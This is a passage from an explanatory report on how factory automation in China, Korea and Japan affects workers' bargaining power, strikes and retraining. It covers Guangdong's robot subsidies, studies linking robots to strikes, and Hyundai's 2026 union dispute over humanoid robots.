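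Several of the eight firms sped up automation partly to avoid strikes, and one manager told Yang and Luo that machines were easier to manage than people. The firms had received little or no subsidy, largely because Guangdong favored Chinese-made robots and they imported theirs from Japan. None of them dismissed workers because of automation, and the largest reduction in staff between 2013 and 2017 was about 15 percent. Almost 75 percent of production workers thought it was reasonable for their firm to automate.

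The policy against dismissals was an unwritten promise that employers could drop at any time, and workers were becoming easier to replace. Firms rotated them through several jobs, which taught them more tasks but also meant that other workers could do their jobs. At most of the firms, workers had less time for each task than before. Most workers said that their pay had not changed much after the new machines arrived.

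None of the unions had raised automation in wage talks. The chair of one union reasoned that if the company had 1,500 employees instead of 2,000 and the same profit rate, each employee would get more. This reasoning ignores the 500 people who would no longer work there, and it assumes that the rest would keep their bargaining power. In the formula, a union that negotiates only over wages can win a larger share of the gap while machines shrink it. If the welder's union raised β from 0.4 to 0.6 after the robot appeared, the wage would be 4,400 yuan, below the 6,900 the welder earned before.

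### Labor shortages and rising wages

Factory wages in Guangdong rose quickly while robots spread, which seems to contradict the idea that machines weaken workers' bargaining power. Average pay in six metal and electronics industries grew 2.5 to 3 times between 2011 and 2019, according to Luethje et al. Employers were short of workers throughout, and more than 90 percent of the firms in Wu and Sun's survey had trouble recruiting.

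In the formula, a labor shortage raises a worker's outside option because other employers offer more. Huang and Sharif argue that workers' outside option did rise. The number of migrant workers was still growing, from 253 million in 2011 to 274 million in 2014, but better incomes in the countryside allowed people to turn down bad factory jobs. The table shows the invented welder's wage before and after a rise in the outside option.

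| Firm's alternative to the welder | Wage if other jobs pay 3,500 yuan | Wage if other jobs pay 4,500 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Another welder, at 12,000 yuan | 6,900 | 7,500 |
| Robot, at 5,000 yuan | 4,100 | 4,700 |
| Subsidized robot, at 4,250 yuan | 3,800 | None: the firm buys the robot |

When the unsubsidized robot is available, the shortage raises the welder's pay by 15 percent, but the welder still earns 2,800 yuan less than if the robot did not exist. Wages can therefore rise even though machines have weakened workers' bargaining power. The table also shows why a subsidy's effects can vary over time. When other jobs pay little, the subsidy lowers the welder's wage, but the welder keeps the job. In a shortage, the welder loses the job but can move to another that pays 4,500 yuan, slightly less than before.

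The objection holds for young, mobile workers, who lose little from machines as long as other employers want them. It is weaker for people like the veterans at the door factory, who were too old to be sure of finding another job. Ageing may keep labor scarce for decades, but it also puts more workers in that position. The average age of Guangdong's factory workers has already risen from under 30 to over 30.

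A better test of bargaining power is whether pay kept up with productivity, but the figures conflict. Luethje and his co-authors cite provincial union data showing that output per worker in the six industries rose almost fourfold, well ahead of pay. But their figures from the provincial yearbook show much smaller increases over the same years: 46 percent in cars, 61 percent in electrical machinery, and 102 percent in computers and communications equipment. By those figures, pay grew faster than output per worker. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether workers' share of the gains fell.

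Labor shortages can also ease. *Little to Lose* reports that 72 percent of Guangdong manufacturers in a 2023 survey by one of its authors had some shortage of labor, compared with almost 90 percent before the pandemic. The two samples differ, so this is only weak evidence that shortages eased. According to Made in China Journal's *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?*, Guangdong also froze its minimum wage from 2015 to 2017, which held down basic pay at the many factories that tie it to the minimum.

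### Who got training

Workers can regain bargaining power by learning skills the new machines require, but employers gave most of the training to people who already had status. Huang cites research on automating firms where managers received 32 days of training, technicians 26 and operators 9. Huang also cites other research that found women received much less in-house training than men, because most employers thought women feared machines or were bad at logical thinking.

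Few operators could pay for training themselves. In 2016 a private school in Dongguan charged 6,000 yuan for a basic two-month, full-time robotics course and 15,800 yuan for an advanced one. The basic course cost about six weeks' average pay, and a full-time student also gave up two months' wages. Most students were already electricians or maintenance workers. China has since launched a national retraining drive, and Sixth Tone's *In China's Factory Belt, Workers Race to Survive the Robot Era* describes a 38-year-old in Foshan who was already an electrical engineer before learning to run a robotic arm on a specialized course.

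Employers can choose whether to retrain workers when they automate. Luethje and his co-authors describe two large appliance makers that automated in similar ways. One cut its air-conditioner workforce from 50,000 in 2011 to 16,000 in 2018, usually offered displaced assembly workers no retraining, and left programming to engineers and outside firms. The other trained assembly workers to supervise the new equipment and tied their pay to graded skills. The second company's workers are harder to replace because they know how to keep the machines running.

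### The US Air Force and machine tools

A machine's design can also determine whether a firm still needs skilled workers, and governments can influence that design. The best-known argument for this is in David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automatic machine tools after the Second World War.

In 1946 and 1947, engineers at General Electric developed record-playback, in which a machine recorded a machinist's movements in cutting a part and then repeated them. The firm still needed a skilled machinist to make each recording. Under the rival method, numerical control, a programmer turned a mathematical description of the part into instructions for the machine, so the firm could move much of the skill from the shop floor to an office. In the formula's terms, numerical control lowered the employer's fallback cost more than record-playback did.

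The military spent $62 million developing numerical control, according to notes on Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*. The Air Force worked on it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1949 to 1959. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small private firms. General Electric had just been through the largest strike in its history, and its managers saw record-playback as defective because it still depended on machinists. Noble argued that the Air Force, rather than manufacturers trying to cut costs, created the market for numerical control, and that industry rejected equally promising methods because they left control with skilled workers.

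The Air Force influenced the kind of machine firms used, as well as how many they bought. Dongguan's program could do the same on a smaller scale because, according to Huang and Sharif, applicants had to show that their projects would cut staff. A machine that let a carpenter make twice as many doors would have met that condition only if the factory then employed fewer carpenters.

Noble's account had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's memorial *David Noble*. There was also a technical case for numerical control. The Air Force wanted large, intricate aircraft parts cut to exact dimensions, which is hard to do by hand and therefore hard to record. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, numerical control succeeded both because it could automate general-purpose machine tools and because it gave managers more control. If both reasons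 mattered, it is hard to know which method firms would have chosen without the Air Force's money.

In a published exchange with the journalist James Fallows, Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, argued that large aerospace firms, where programming and cutting were separate jobs, had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines. Most of the rest were in small workshops, where Kuttner thought numerical control gave workers more skill. Fallows admired Noble's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers.

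*Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) supports part of each view. It compares American industries that were more and less exposed to computerized machine tools from the 1970s onward. The more exposed industries invested more, became more productive and employed more people overall. Within them, less-educated workers lost jobs while college graduates gained them, which fits Noble's claim that the work moved from machinists to people with more schooling. The study does not test whether record-playback would have left machinists with more bargaining power, because few firms ever used the method.

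## Strikes, protest and votes

Strikes may push Chinese firms and officials toward robots, as the strike at General Electric may have pushed its managers away from record-playback. But some workers also lose jobs or pay because of robots, which can lead to strikes. If provinces with more robots have more strikes, either effect could be the reason. Judging a machine-substitution campaign therefore requires knowing whether it is a response to unrest, a cause of it, or both.

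### From strikes to machines

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Robots and protest*, ask whether more protest by Chinese workers leads to more automation. A successful strike raises wages, and higher wages alone can make a robot worth buying. The furniture maker's robot pays for itself once a post costs 62,500 yuan a year. If a strike wins a 5 percent raise, from 60,000 to 63,000 yuan, the firm buys the robot, but it would have done the same after a rise in the minimum wage. A strike has a separate effect only if the owner wants to avoid the next one. An owner who expects stoppages to cost 5,000 yuan a year, and expects the robot to prevent them, buys it even at the old wage.

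The eight Guangdong car-parts suppliers that Yang and Luo studied had reason to automate both because they feared strikes and because pay rose quickly after the strikes of 2010. The only evidence for telling these motives apart is the managers' own accounts. Those strikes also spread from Honda's parts plants to more than 20 other car plants, so a firm could have had reason to automate without having a strike of its own.

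According to *The robots strike back?* (2026), strikes in Europe seem to go along with more automation where industrial relations are liberal, with few rules binding employers, but to slow automation where relations are more regulated and cooperative. Guangdong's factories look more like the liberal case, since even the elected unions at the car-parts suppliers never bargained over machines.

### From protests to subsidies

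Governments may respond to strikes too. *Economic Policy Making in Non-Democratic Settings* (Rickard 2022), a conference draft, examines Chinese subsidies to producers from 2009 onward. When labor protests in a province increased, it received more subsidies in the following years. Rickard controlled for fixed differences between provinces and for economic growth, exports, foreign investment and the number of firms, so the result is not simply due to large industrial provinces having more protests and more subsidies.

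Rickard argues that leaders who face no elections treat protests as information about discontent and worry that the protests will spread. Arresting protesters can provoke more resistance, and better welfare for everyone is expensive and cannot be targeted at the places where people are protesting. Leaders can instead subsidize employers in those places, which may save the jobs that workers are protesting about.

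Rickard's data cover producer subsidies in general, such as the fund for Xinjiang's textile industry that the central government announced in 2016, and do not separate out subsidies for robots. Rickard's explanation fits robot subsidies poorly because it depends on subsidies that protect jobs, whereas Dongguan asked applicants to show that their projects would cut staff. Protests at state-owned enterprises also brought more subsidies, while protests at foreign firms did not consistently do so, and state firms were not the main targets of Dongguan's program. The draft is therefore evidence that the Chinese state spends money where workers protest, but not that it pays for robots to replace the protesters.

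### From machines to strikes

Giuntella and Wang (2019), in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, tested whether robots cause strikes. Their working paper was an early version of the household study of jobs, pay and hours described above. The Chinese government publishes no strike statistics, so they used the Strike Map of China Labour Bulletin (CLB), a labor-rights group in Hong Kong. CLB staff monitored Chinese social media and recorded the date, place, industry, number of participants and cause of each incident they found. The map lists about 8,000 incidents for 2011 to 2016, with a peak of 2,774 in 2015, twice as many as in 2014.

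Giuntella and Wang divided each province's yearly incidents by its number of workers in 2000 and related this rate to the province's robot exposure, which they calculated from its mix of industries, as they did for cities. They had 186 observations, covering 31 provinces over six years. They controlled for fixed differences between provinces and for changes common to the whole country, and again used European robot numbers as the instrument. The table shows how many standard deviations the incident rate rose when robot exposure rose by one standard deviation.

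| Cause of the strike or protest | All industries | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Any | +0.29 | +0.54 |
| Wages | +0.33 | +0.64 |
| Layoffs, closures or relocations | +0.67 | +0.85 |

The estimate for all strikes is imprecise, with plausible values from just below zero to about 0.63. The manufacturing estimates are more precise. Strikes in construction, where robots are rare, did not clearly change.

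The data sort incidents into broad causes and do not identify strikes over new machines. Giuntella and Wang counted an incident as layoff-related if its description mentioned a layoff, a closure or a relocation. An incident at a factory that went bankrupt or moved to Vietnam would count, even if the factory had never bought a robot. Layoff-related incidents rose from 7 in 2011 to 385 in 2016, and they show the largest effect in the table.

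*How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), a later version of the study, focuses on how families cope and no longer includes the strike result among its main findings. The version that Giuntella and colleagues published in 2025 has no strike analysis in its main text and does not explain the change. It leaves the political consequences of automation to future research.

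The strike result may have been dropped because a count of strikes by province fits awkwardly into a study that follows individuals, not because it was wrong. Still, it has been through several fewer rounds of checks than the job losses. The 2022 version also suggests one reason why lost income need not lead to protest. Families in cities with more robots kept up their spending by borrowing about 10 percent more.

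### The export slowdown

The largest problem with the strike result is that it covers the same years as the slump in Chinese exports.

Campante, Chor and Li (2019), in *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown*, found that the slump caused strikes. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from 2013 to 2015. To isolate the part of each prefecture's export loss that came from abroad, they combined its earlier exports with later changes in world trade in those products. Where the fall in exports was one standard deviation more severe, there were 0.27 more strikes per million workers, an increase of more than a quarter over the median of 0.96. The extra strikes were in manufacturing and mostly concerned unpaid wages. In Dongguan, several hundred workers marched in the spring of 2015 after their clothing factory closed overnight and the manager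 could not be found.

The effects of the slump and of robots are hard to separate because both depended on a place's industries. In the earlier example, City A had 40 percent of its workers in electronics and City B 10 percent, so a doubling of robots in that industry raised City A's exposure four times as much. If electronics firms instead lost a tenth of their orders and cut a tenth of their staff, City A would lose 4 percent of its jobs and City B 1 percent, again a fourfold difference. Either event would cause more strikes in City A, and robot exposure would predict those strikes equally well. The European instrument cannot separate the two effects, because a fall in world demand affects the same industries everywhere.

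Giuntella and Wang did not control for exports or for production moving abroad when they estimated the effect on strikes. The household study still found job losses after adding such controls, which makes an effect on strikes plausible, but nobody appears to have published the same check for strikes.

Robots may also have prevented some strikes. Ma and colleagues found that prefectures with more robots lost fewer jobs when exports fell. A factory that survives a bad year can usually pay its workers, and unpaid wages were the main cause of the strikes that Campante and colleagues traced to the fall in exports. A complete estimate would include both the strikes that robots prevented and those they caused.

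### What strike counts miss

CLB could record only incidents that somebody posted online and that its staff saw before censors removed them. Chuang's *Picking Quarrels* describes a couple, Lu and Li, who searched social media every night for three years to find news of protests before censors deleted it. State security forces drove them out of several towns. Official media do not supply the missing reports. In International Viewpoint's *China's labour movement under fire*, a researcher who compiled an earlier set of strike data explains that state outlets tend to confirm what people already know and then describe how the government resolved the dispute.

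The share of strikes that CLB missed probably varied by place and year, which could bias the statistics. CLB's count rose more than fourteenfold, from 184 incidents in 2011, the first year of the map, to 2,664 in 2016, and some of that rise probably came from better monitoring. If a province had 100 strikes every year and CLB found 20 in one year and 40 in the next, the count would double although the number of strikes hadn't changed. Giuntella and Wang's method removes any improvement in monitoring that was the same across the country. But if CLB's monitoring improved more in Guangdong, next door to its office, than in the interior, part of the difference would be wrongly counted as an effect of Guangdong's robots. Censorship could have the opposite effect if local officials deleted the most posts where unrest was worst.

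Campante and colleagues found that CLB's figures were correlated across provinces with official counts of labor disputes that went to arbitration or mediation. This supports the broad pattern in CLB's data, but gives less reassurance about small disputes. The two-hour stoppage at the Dongguan door factory might never have reached social media, and if it had, CLB would probably have recorded it as a dispute over pay.

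Court records do not depend on what censors leave online. Tang, Xiao and Luo (2024), in *Do robots sharpen labour lawsuits in developing countries?*, used data on Chinese cities from 2007 to 2019 and found that more robots were associated with more labor lawsuits. They attribute this to robots replacing workers, especially in manufacturing. Workers replaced by machines may also be more likely to sue than to strike, since a dismissed worker can sue alone for severance pay but needs colleagues to strike. However, the export slump came in the middle of this period, so lawsuits over closures could account for part of the increase.

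Data on strikes in China are also becoming scarcer. The researcher in the International Viewpoint interview called CLB's map the best resource on strikes for the decade after the earlier data end, and had just heard that CLB was shutting down. Economists studying how today's AI affects labor unrest in China will have to find another source.

### Can both be true?

Strikes can lead firms to automate, and automation can also cause strikes, because the two effects may involve different workers at different times. A car-parts firm might automate a welding line after a strike, leaving the remaining welders with less bargaining power and making another strike there less likely. Two years later, older workers it no longer needs might protest over their severance pay. The total number of strikes could rise or fall.

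Displaced workers may also leave instead of protesting. Giuntella and Wang found that migrants' share of the population fell in provinces with more robots, although the published article reported no clear effect on whether individual workers moved. Protest over machines seems to have been rare while jobs were plentiful, which fits the few disputes Huang found and the mostly favorable answers in Wu and Sun's survey.

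Managers have said they automated to avoid strikes, which is direct but narrow evidence of that motive. The evidence that automation causes strikes covers the whole country, but the export slump could still explain the strikes instead. Neither body of evidence shows what additional effect subsidies have.

Dates would help separate the two effects. Dongguan recorded when each firm declared its project and when it finished, and CLB recorded when and where each strike happened. Strikes should cluster before firms declare their projects if strikes lead to automation, and after the machines arrive if automation leads to strikes. Some workers would strike as soon as they heard of the plan, so strikes between declaration and installation would be ambiguous.

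But recorded strikes are too rare for this to work in one city. At the median rate of 0.96 incidents per million workers a year, a thousand firms with 100 workers each would have about one recorded strike in ten years. The rate in Dongguan was probably much higher, but even ten times as many strikes would be too few. Lawsuits are more promising if researchers can match them to employers.

Researchers could instead compare cities before and after they began to subsidize robots, as Ma did for patents and new firms. But if cities tend to start a subsidy after an unusually bad year for strikes, strikes will probably fall the next year anyway, and the subsidy will seem to have caused the drop. Researchers could avoid this problem by using rules that exclude firms below a certain size. In Shantou, for example, only firms with yearly sales above 20 million yuan could apply, so researchers could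 compare disputes at firms just above and just below the limit.

### Party secretaries and voters

Chinese workers cannot vote out a local leader, but strikes can damage the leader's career. Campante and colleagues found that the central government was more likely to replace a prefecture's party secretary, its highest official, if the prefecture had more strikes than its economic conditions predicted. A secretary whose prefecture had five strikes was fairly safe if its lost exports predicted five, but at greater risk if they predicted two. The usual penalty was a sideways move within the first three years, which hurt the secretary's chances of promotion.

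Leaders in the prefectures with the worst export losses spent more on public security and social programs, and placed more emphasis on *weiwen*, or "maintaining social stability", in their annual reports. Younger secretaries, with more of their careers ahead of them, increased both kinds of spending more than older ones did. Prefectures with stronger finances tended to favor social programs over security.

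A party secretary's career may suffer if the city has more strikes over machines than would be expected from its economy, however many robots it has installed. Secretaries running robot campaigns therefore have reason to favor firms that reduce staff through resignations over firms that dismiss people. Firms automating in Dongguan mostly relied on resignations, although they had their own reasons to avoid dismissals.

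In democracies, workers who lose from automation can respond by voting. *We Were the Robots* (2019), by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, examines automation and voting in Western Europe, and Frey, Berger and Chen studied the 2016 presidential election in the United States. Giuntella and Wang cite this research as evidence that exposure to automation may have contributed to polarization and populism. Part of the reason may be that robots weaken unions, which would otherwise voice workers' complaints and help them strike or bargain over machines. Research described in IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat* tracked union membership across regions and industries in Western Europe and found that industrial robots contributed to its decline.

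Robots seem to have added jobs in Japan and reduced them in Korea. If voters turn against governments because robots cost them jobs, the reaction should be weaker in Japan than in Korea.

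## Relations between the state and workers

Chinese workers could not vote on the machine-substitution campaigns, and few had any other way to influence them. Officials wrote the rules, owners chose the machines, and Huang found that workers in most firms had no part in decisions about automation. In Korea and Japan, unions won a say over new technology at some large companies, but both countries also subsidize small firms, where unions are rare.

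### Officials and firms in Guangdong

Between 2017 and 2019, the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei interviewed 92 local officials, managers of electronics manufacturers, and current and former workers to study how they dealt with one another in Guangdong's campaign. The electronics industry was China's second-largest buyer of industrial robots. Lei (2022) concluded in *Upgrading China through Automation* that officials and firms served each other's interests while low-skilled workers lost out. Than (2021), summarizing an early draft of the study, describes what each group told Lei.

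The officials believed that technology and highly skilled people ("talent") would upgrade the economy. They saw their job as helping factories install robots and creating a market for Chinese robot makers, and their superiors judged them partly on how many robots local firms adopted. The officials did not seem concerned about what would happen to low-skilled workers. They expected the migrants to go back to where they came from if machines ever took over completely.

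Most managers were more skeptical. Some had already automated the tasks that suited robots. When subsidies arrived, they installed more robots and found that the new ones could not assemble small, delicate parts fast enough. Products also changed so often that engineers had to keep redesigning the lines. One manager said that "the human body is magic". Managers complained that other companies gamed the system to get subsidies and contracts, and that officials overestimated what robots could do.

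The same managers, however, exaggerated their robots' productivity to officials and journalists. Firms that officials regarded as "high-tech" had better access to government resources, so a robot could be worth buying for the reputation it brought. The furniture maker's robot in the earlier example fell 4,000 yuan a year short of paying for itself, so a high-tech reputation worth more than that would have made it profitable without any subsidy. Officials, in turn, needed the firms' numbers to meet their own targets.

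Lei's interviews also cast doubt on official counts of replaced workers. Managers said that Guangdong's factories needed fewer people mainly because companies had moved production to cheaper countries such as Vietnam. A firm that had moved one line abroad and put robots on another could have attributed all the lost jobs to the robots. But Lei studied an industry in which assembly is unusually hard to automate. Robots more than doubled output per worker at the Dongguan helmet factory, so managers in other industries may have had less reason to exaggerate.

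Most low-skilled workers shared the government's view that automation was good for the country, although its policies offered them the least. Their worries varied with age. Workers in their twenties expected to move into delivery and other platform work or to learn to operate robots. Those in their thirties worried most, because they needed steady jobs to support their families and feared for their children's prospects. Those in their forties were largely indifferent because they planned to retire to their hometowns soon.

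The veterans at the Dongguan door factory were also in their forties, but they went on strike over a new machine. Skill probably explains the difference better than age, because the veterans were craftsmen with more pay to lose than Lei's low-skilled workers.

### Why Dongguan paid firms but not displaced workers

Huang asked a Dongguan official why the government subsidized firms that upgraded but not the workers they displaced. The official replied that people petitioned about unpaid wages and bosses who had run away, but that the official knew of no one who had petitioned about being replaced by a machine. Petitioning means taking a complaint to a government "letters and visits" office, often the only channel open to a worker without a lawyer or a union.

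Elfstrom (2017), in *Resistance, Repression, Responsiveness*, collected data on strikes, protests and riots in China and found that when unrest rose, so did spending on public security and the number of employment disputes decided in workers' favor. Guangdong, which had more unrest than Jiangsu, the industrial province north of Shanghai, had both more crackdowns and more policy experiments. Elfstrom argues that unrest threatens local officials' careers, which forces them to act. This would give them little reason to respond to grievances that cause no unrest.

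Displaced workers had several reasons not to petition. Many had formally resigned after their employer cut their overtime, and others had never been hired. They also had little legal basis for complaint, because an employer may lawfully buy a robot and pay the severance it owes, whereas withholding wages is illegal. China's Labor Contract Law requires employers to discuss major matters such as pay, hours and training with their staff, but its list does not mention new machinery. The lack of petitions therefore reflects workers' lack of a recognized claim over machines and does not show that machines did them no harm.

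A union could have made such a claim on their behalf. But the Communist Party leads the ACFTU, so a local branch that opposed a subsidized machine would have been opposing the local government's policy. Huang found that automation seldom came up even in firms with collective bargaining. The union at the Guangzhou car-seat plant is a partial exception, but it bargained only over the welders' allowance, after the company had bought the robots.

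### Retraining

China now spends public money on retraining workers as well as on machines. Guangdong has pledged 5 billion yuan over three years to retrain 3 million industrial workers, with an emphasis on AI-related jobs, Sixth Tone reported in 2025. The total is two-thirds of the 7.5 billion yuan the province promised for factory renovation in 2015–17, but it comes to about 1,700 yuan per worker, less than a third of the price of the basic robotics course in Dongguan.

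In Foshan, schools, firms and the government share the cost of robotics training. Companies receive a subsidy when an employee earns an intermediate or advanced robotics certificate. This helps workers whose employers want to keep them, but those who have already lost their jobs have no employer to claim the money. Individuals can also pay for courses themselves, as one assembly-line worker at an appliance maker did before becoming a technical manager.

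The people who benefited most in the Foshan report already had technical skills. They include an electrical engineer, a die-casting specialist and two men who had chosen robotics over civil engineering. A training firm in Hangzhou reported that employers now want a college degree for maintenance jobs that once required a technical diploma. In the household study of Chinese workers, people with a middle school education or less lost the most jobs, so the training may do little for those who need it most.

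Many firms were reluctant too. Small factories usually have one worker at each station, so sending someone to a class stops production. Only one of the eight Dongguan manufacturers that Huang studied had invested in training its workers. Teachers at a private center in Foshan said that employees sent by their companies often treated the course as a formality, and one teacher suggested linking it to higher pay. Shunde Polytechnic University's government-backed program had 20 full-time teaching and administrative staff and was struggling to recruit companies.

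Even successful retraining cannot save every job on a line, because an automated line needs fewer workers. The electrical engineer, whose company installs and maintains robots, estimated that automation shrinks a line's workforce by about 15 percent. Huang measured reductions of 67 to 85 percent in Dongguan. The engineer's estimate may be lower because the Foshan factories had already automated part of the work.

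### Hyundai's union and the humanoid robots

Korean workers at large companies are better able to resist. Hyundai Motor's collective agreement has long required management to notify the union about new machinery and to agree with it, in a joint committee, on any resulting reassignments and retraining. Few workers have such protection. Between 2015 and 2021, a third or more of workplaces owned by large companies had a union, compared with about 12 to 13 percent of those owned by small and medium firms, according to Kim Jeong-woo (2024) of the Korea Labor Institute. The government's smart-factory subsidies went to small manufacturers, where workers were least likely to have a union.

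In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group unveiled the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. It planned to use Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and to build a US factory able to make 30,000 robots a year. Hyundai's share price rose about 65 percent in two weeks (Chea, *Optimus joins Tesla's line*, 2026). On January 22 Hyundai's Korean union warned its members of "employment shocks" (Reuters, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026) and declared that no robot using the new technology would enter a workplace without an agreement. It suspected that the company would use the robots as an excuse to stop hiring people.

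Chea contrasts Hyundai with Tesla, which has no company-wide union, and with BMW and Mercedes-Benz, whose unions put up little resistance to trials of humanoid robots. But BMW ran its trial in South Carolina and Mercedes-Benz ran its trial in Hungary, while the companies' unions are strongest in Germany. Hyundai likewise chose Georgia, where the Korean union does not represent the workers.

By early July, Hyundai and its union were close to a special agreement to consult on AI, batteries and the running of electric-car plants, according to Edaily's *Hyundai Labor and Management's 'Future Agreement'* (2026). The wider talks then stalled, and the union began partial strikes on July 13. *Hyundai Motor Concludes This Year's Wage Talks* (Choi, 2026) lists the main disputes as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike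 over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) therefore overstates the role of the robots when it describes the stoppage as the car industry's first over humanoids.

Some of the pay demands were also about automation. The union argued that more machines would mean less overtime, night work and weekend work, which would lower incomes even if nobody lost a job. It wanted fixed monthly salaries to replace the hourly pay that the company had used for nearly 60 years. Dongguan's workers also depended on overtime and faced the same risk, but they usually had no union to raise it.

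| Issue | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robots | Compulsory consultation beforehand, guarantees for jobs and conditions | Regular information and a joint response |
| Income lost to automation | Fixed monthly salaries | A joint study |
| Base pay per month | +149,600 won | +100,000 won |
| Performance pay | 30 percent of the previous year's net profit | 400 percent of base pay plus 12.7 million won |
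| Regular bonus | Increase to 800 percent | Postponed to the 2027 talks |

The demands come from *Hyundai Motor Talks to Resume After Summer Break* (Seol, 2026), and the terms come from the agreement the two sides reached on August 25. By then the union had struck 15 times for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The company lost more than 1 trillion won ($724 million) in sales, according to *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026). About 62 percent of the members who voted approved the deal.

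Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 production workers, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. Kwon and Hwang (2026), in *Building a Robot Factory but Hiring 500 Production Workers*, describe the deal as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got jobs. But more than 2,000 production workers retire every year. If Hyundai hires no one else and the retirement age stays the same, the recruits will replace only about one in eight of the workers retiring in 2027 and 2028. The workforce would shrink by more than 3,500 without dismissals, much as it did in Dongguan's factories, so the union protected its current members better than the people who might have replaced them.

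Hyundai's sister company, Kia, reached a tentative deal with its union on the same day. According to Hong (2026), a separate accord at Kia committed both sides to protecting jobs by making the company more competitive, but it didn't limit robots either.

The state played a small formal part in the Hyundai dispute. Korean law requires a union to go through mediation at the National Labor Relations Commission before it strikes, but mediators can only propose terms and do not decide whether a firm may install robots.

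### Does the "Yellow Envelope" law cover robots?

Korea's parliament amended the trade union law in August 2025, and the changes took effect on March 10, 2026. The amendment limits damages claims against strikers. Koreans call it the "Yellow Envelope" law after the envelopes in which supporters sent money to strikers whom a court had ordered to pay damages. As part of the August deal, Hyundai dropped its damages claims against its own union.

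The amendment widens the legal definition of a labor dispute, which had centered on working conditions, to include management decisions that affect those conditions. It does not mention automation, but a plan to put robots on a line in Ulsan, Hyundai's main Korean base, and move its workers elsewhere would probably count as such a decision. The Georgia plan is a harder case because it does not directly change anyone's job in Korea. Where the law applies, workers have firmer grounds to bargain and strike over automation, but the company does not have to agree to their terms.

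The law also changes whom workers can bargain with. A company now counts as an employer if it has real and specific control over workers' conditions, even if another firm employs them. This could matter a great deal to subcontracted workers, whose jobs may depend on whether the main company buys robots.

This rule can apply narrowly, as it did in the first settlement reached under it. In September 2026, Hyundai Steel signed an agreement with the unions of four subsidiaries, according to *First Settlement Between a Main Company and Subcontractors' Unions* (Song 2026). The talks focused on workplace safety because the labor commission had recognized Hyundai Steel as the workers' employer on that issue. The regional labor office supported the negotiations and chaired meetings. Subcontracted workers who wanted to bargain over robots would probably have to show that the main company also controls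 their staffing.

### Consultation and reassignment in Japan

Japanese companies' practice of consulting unions about new machines grew out of a postwar compromise. In 1955 business leaders founded the Japan Productivity Center with government and American support, and it adopted three principles that year. Firms should reassign surplus workers instead of laying them off, consult unions on how to raise productivity, and share the gains fairly among owners, workers and consumers. The principles had no legal force, but many large companies set up joint committees in which managers explained their plans to the union.

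When robots spread in the early 1980s, some unions asked for written guarantees. The best-known agreement is the one Nissan signed with its union in 1983. The company promised to consult the union before introducing new technology and not to dismiss or lay off members because of it. It also promised to train the workers it moved and not to cut their pay or rank. Reassignment was easier in Japan than in many other countries because pay at large firms depended heavily on age and length of service, so a welder who moved to inspection could keep the same wage.

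If the furniture maker had made a promise like Nissan's and could not dismiss anyone, its robot would save 96,000 yuan a year only if the firm had other useful work for the 1.6 people the robot replaced. Such a promise therefore encourages automation at firms that are growing or short of workers and discourages it at firms that only want to cut staff. Japan's carmakers were growing in the early 1980s, so they could keep theirs.

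The technology agreement protected workers from only one cause of job loss. In 1999 Nissan announced that it would cut 21,000 jobs worldwide because of debt and weak sales, which the agreement did not cover.

Many workers never had this protection, because the agreements covered union members, who were mostly regular employees. A firm could install robots and then stop renewing seasonal contracts or give its subcontractors less work. Today about one Japanese employee in six belongs to a union, and in private firms with fewer than 100 employees, fewer than one in a hundred does. The 2024 labor-saving subsidy supports firms of this kind. Its terms reward them for raising pay, but workers at most of them have no union to negotiate over the machine. In nursing homes, too, the jobs that came with subsidized robots went to non-regular staff.

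The government encourages firms to consult their staff, and the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, an official research body, has surveyed how they do so before adopting new technology. Its *Research on the Introduction of New Digital Technology and Labor-Management Communication* (JILPT 2024) treats AI as the latest in a series of changes that began with office automation in the 1970s and microelectronics in the 1980s. In the labor ministry's 2025 survey, 90.9 percent of unions called relations with their employer stable, and 95.2 percent had a collective agreement. But the ministry surveyed only unions with at least 30 members, so these figures leave out most Japanese workers.

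### Why Chinese workers rarely resisted

Chinese workers went on strike thousands of times in the mid-2010s, but rarely over machines. Researchers have offered several explanations, which are hard to separate because they often apply to the same people.

The best-supported explanation is that workers could leave. Huang cites a survey in 19 Guangdong cities in which only about 28 percent of workers worried about unemployment and 62 percent thought it would be easy to find a new job. Wu and Sun found that the option to leave explained part of the difference in worry between migrants and locals. The young workers Lei interviewed planned to leave, while those in their thirties, whose families depended on a steady wage, worried most. Hyundai's workers also fit this explanation, since few could find another job that paid as much.

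Many workers also believed in progress. A migrant in a Dongguan electronics factory told Huang that 100 farmers once could not feed 100 people, whereas two farmers with machines now could, and he expected factories to change in the same way. Lei found the same outlook among most low-skilled workers. This belief cannot explain why workers in their thirties worried more than those in their twenties, since both groups had heard the same official message. Some interviewees may also have repeated that message because it was the safe thing to say.

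Repression limited what workers could do. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982, and workers cannot form an independent union. Despite these restrictions, disputes over unpaid wages still produced many strikes and petitions. Repression was probably more effective at preventing lasting organizations than at preventing single protests. This matters more for automation than for unpaid wages, because workers can demand wages after a firm fails to pay them, but to influence the choice of a machine they need an organization that is involved before the firm buys it.

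Some workers accepted machines because their jobs improved. Most of those in Wu and Sun's survey who had experienced automation said their work had become less strenuous, though the survey reached only people who still had factory jobs. Robots also seem to have reduced serious accidents. The veterans at the door factory gained at first too, and struck only when the owner began hiring cheaper replacements.

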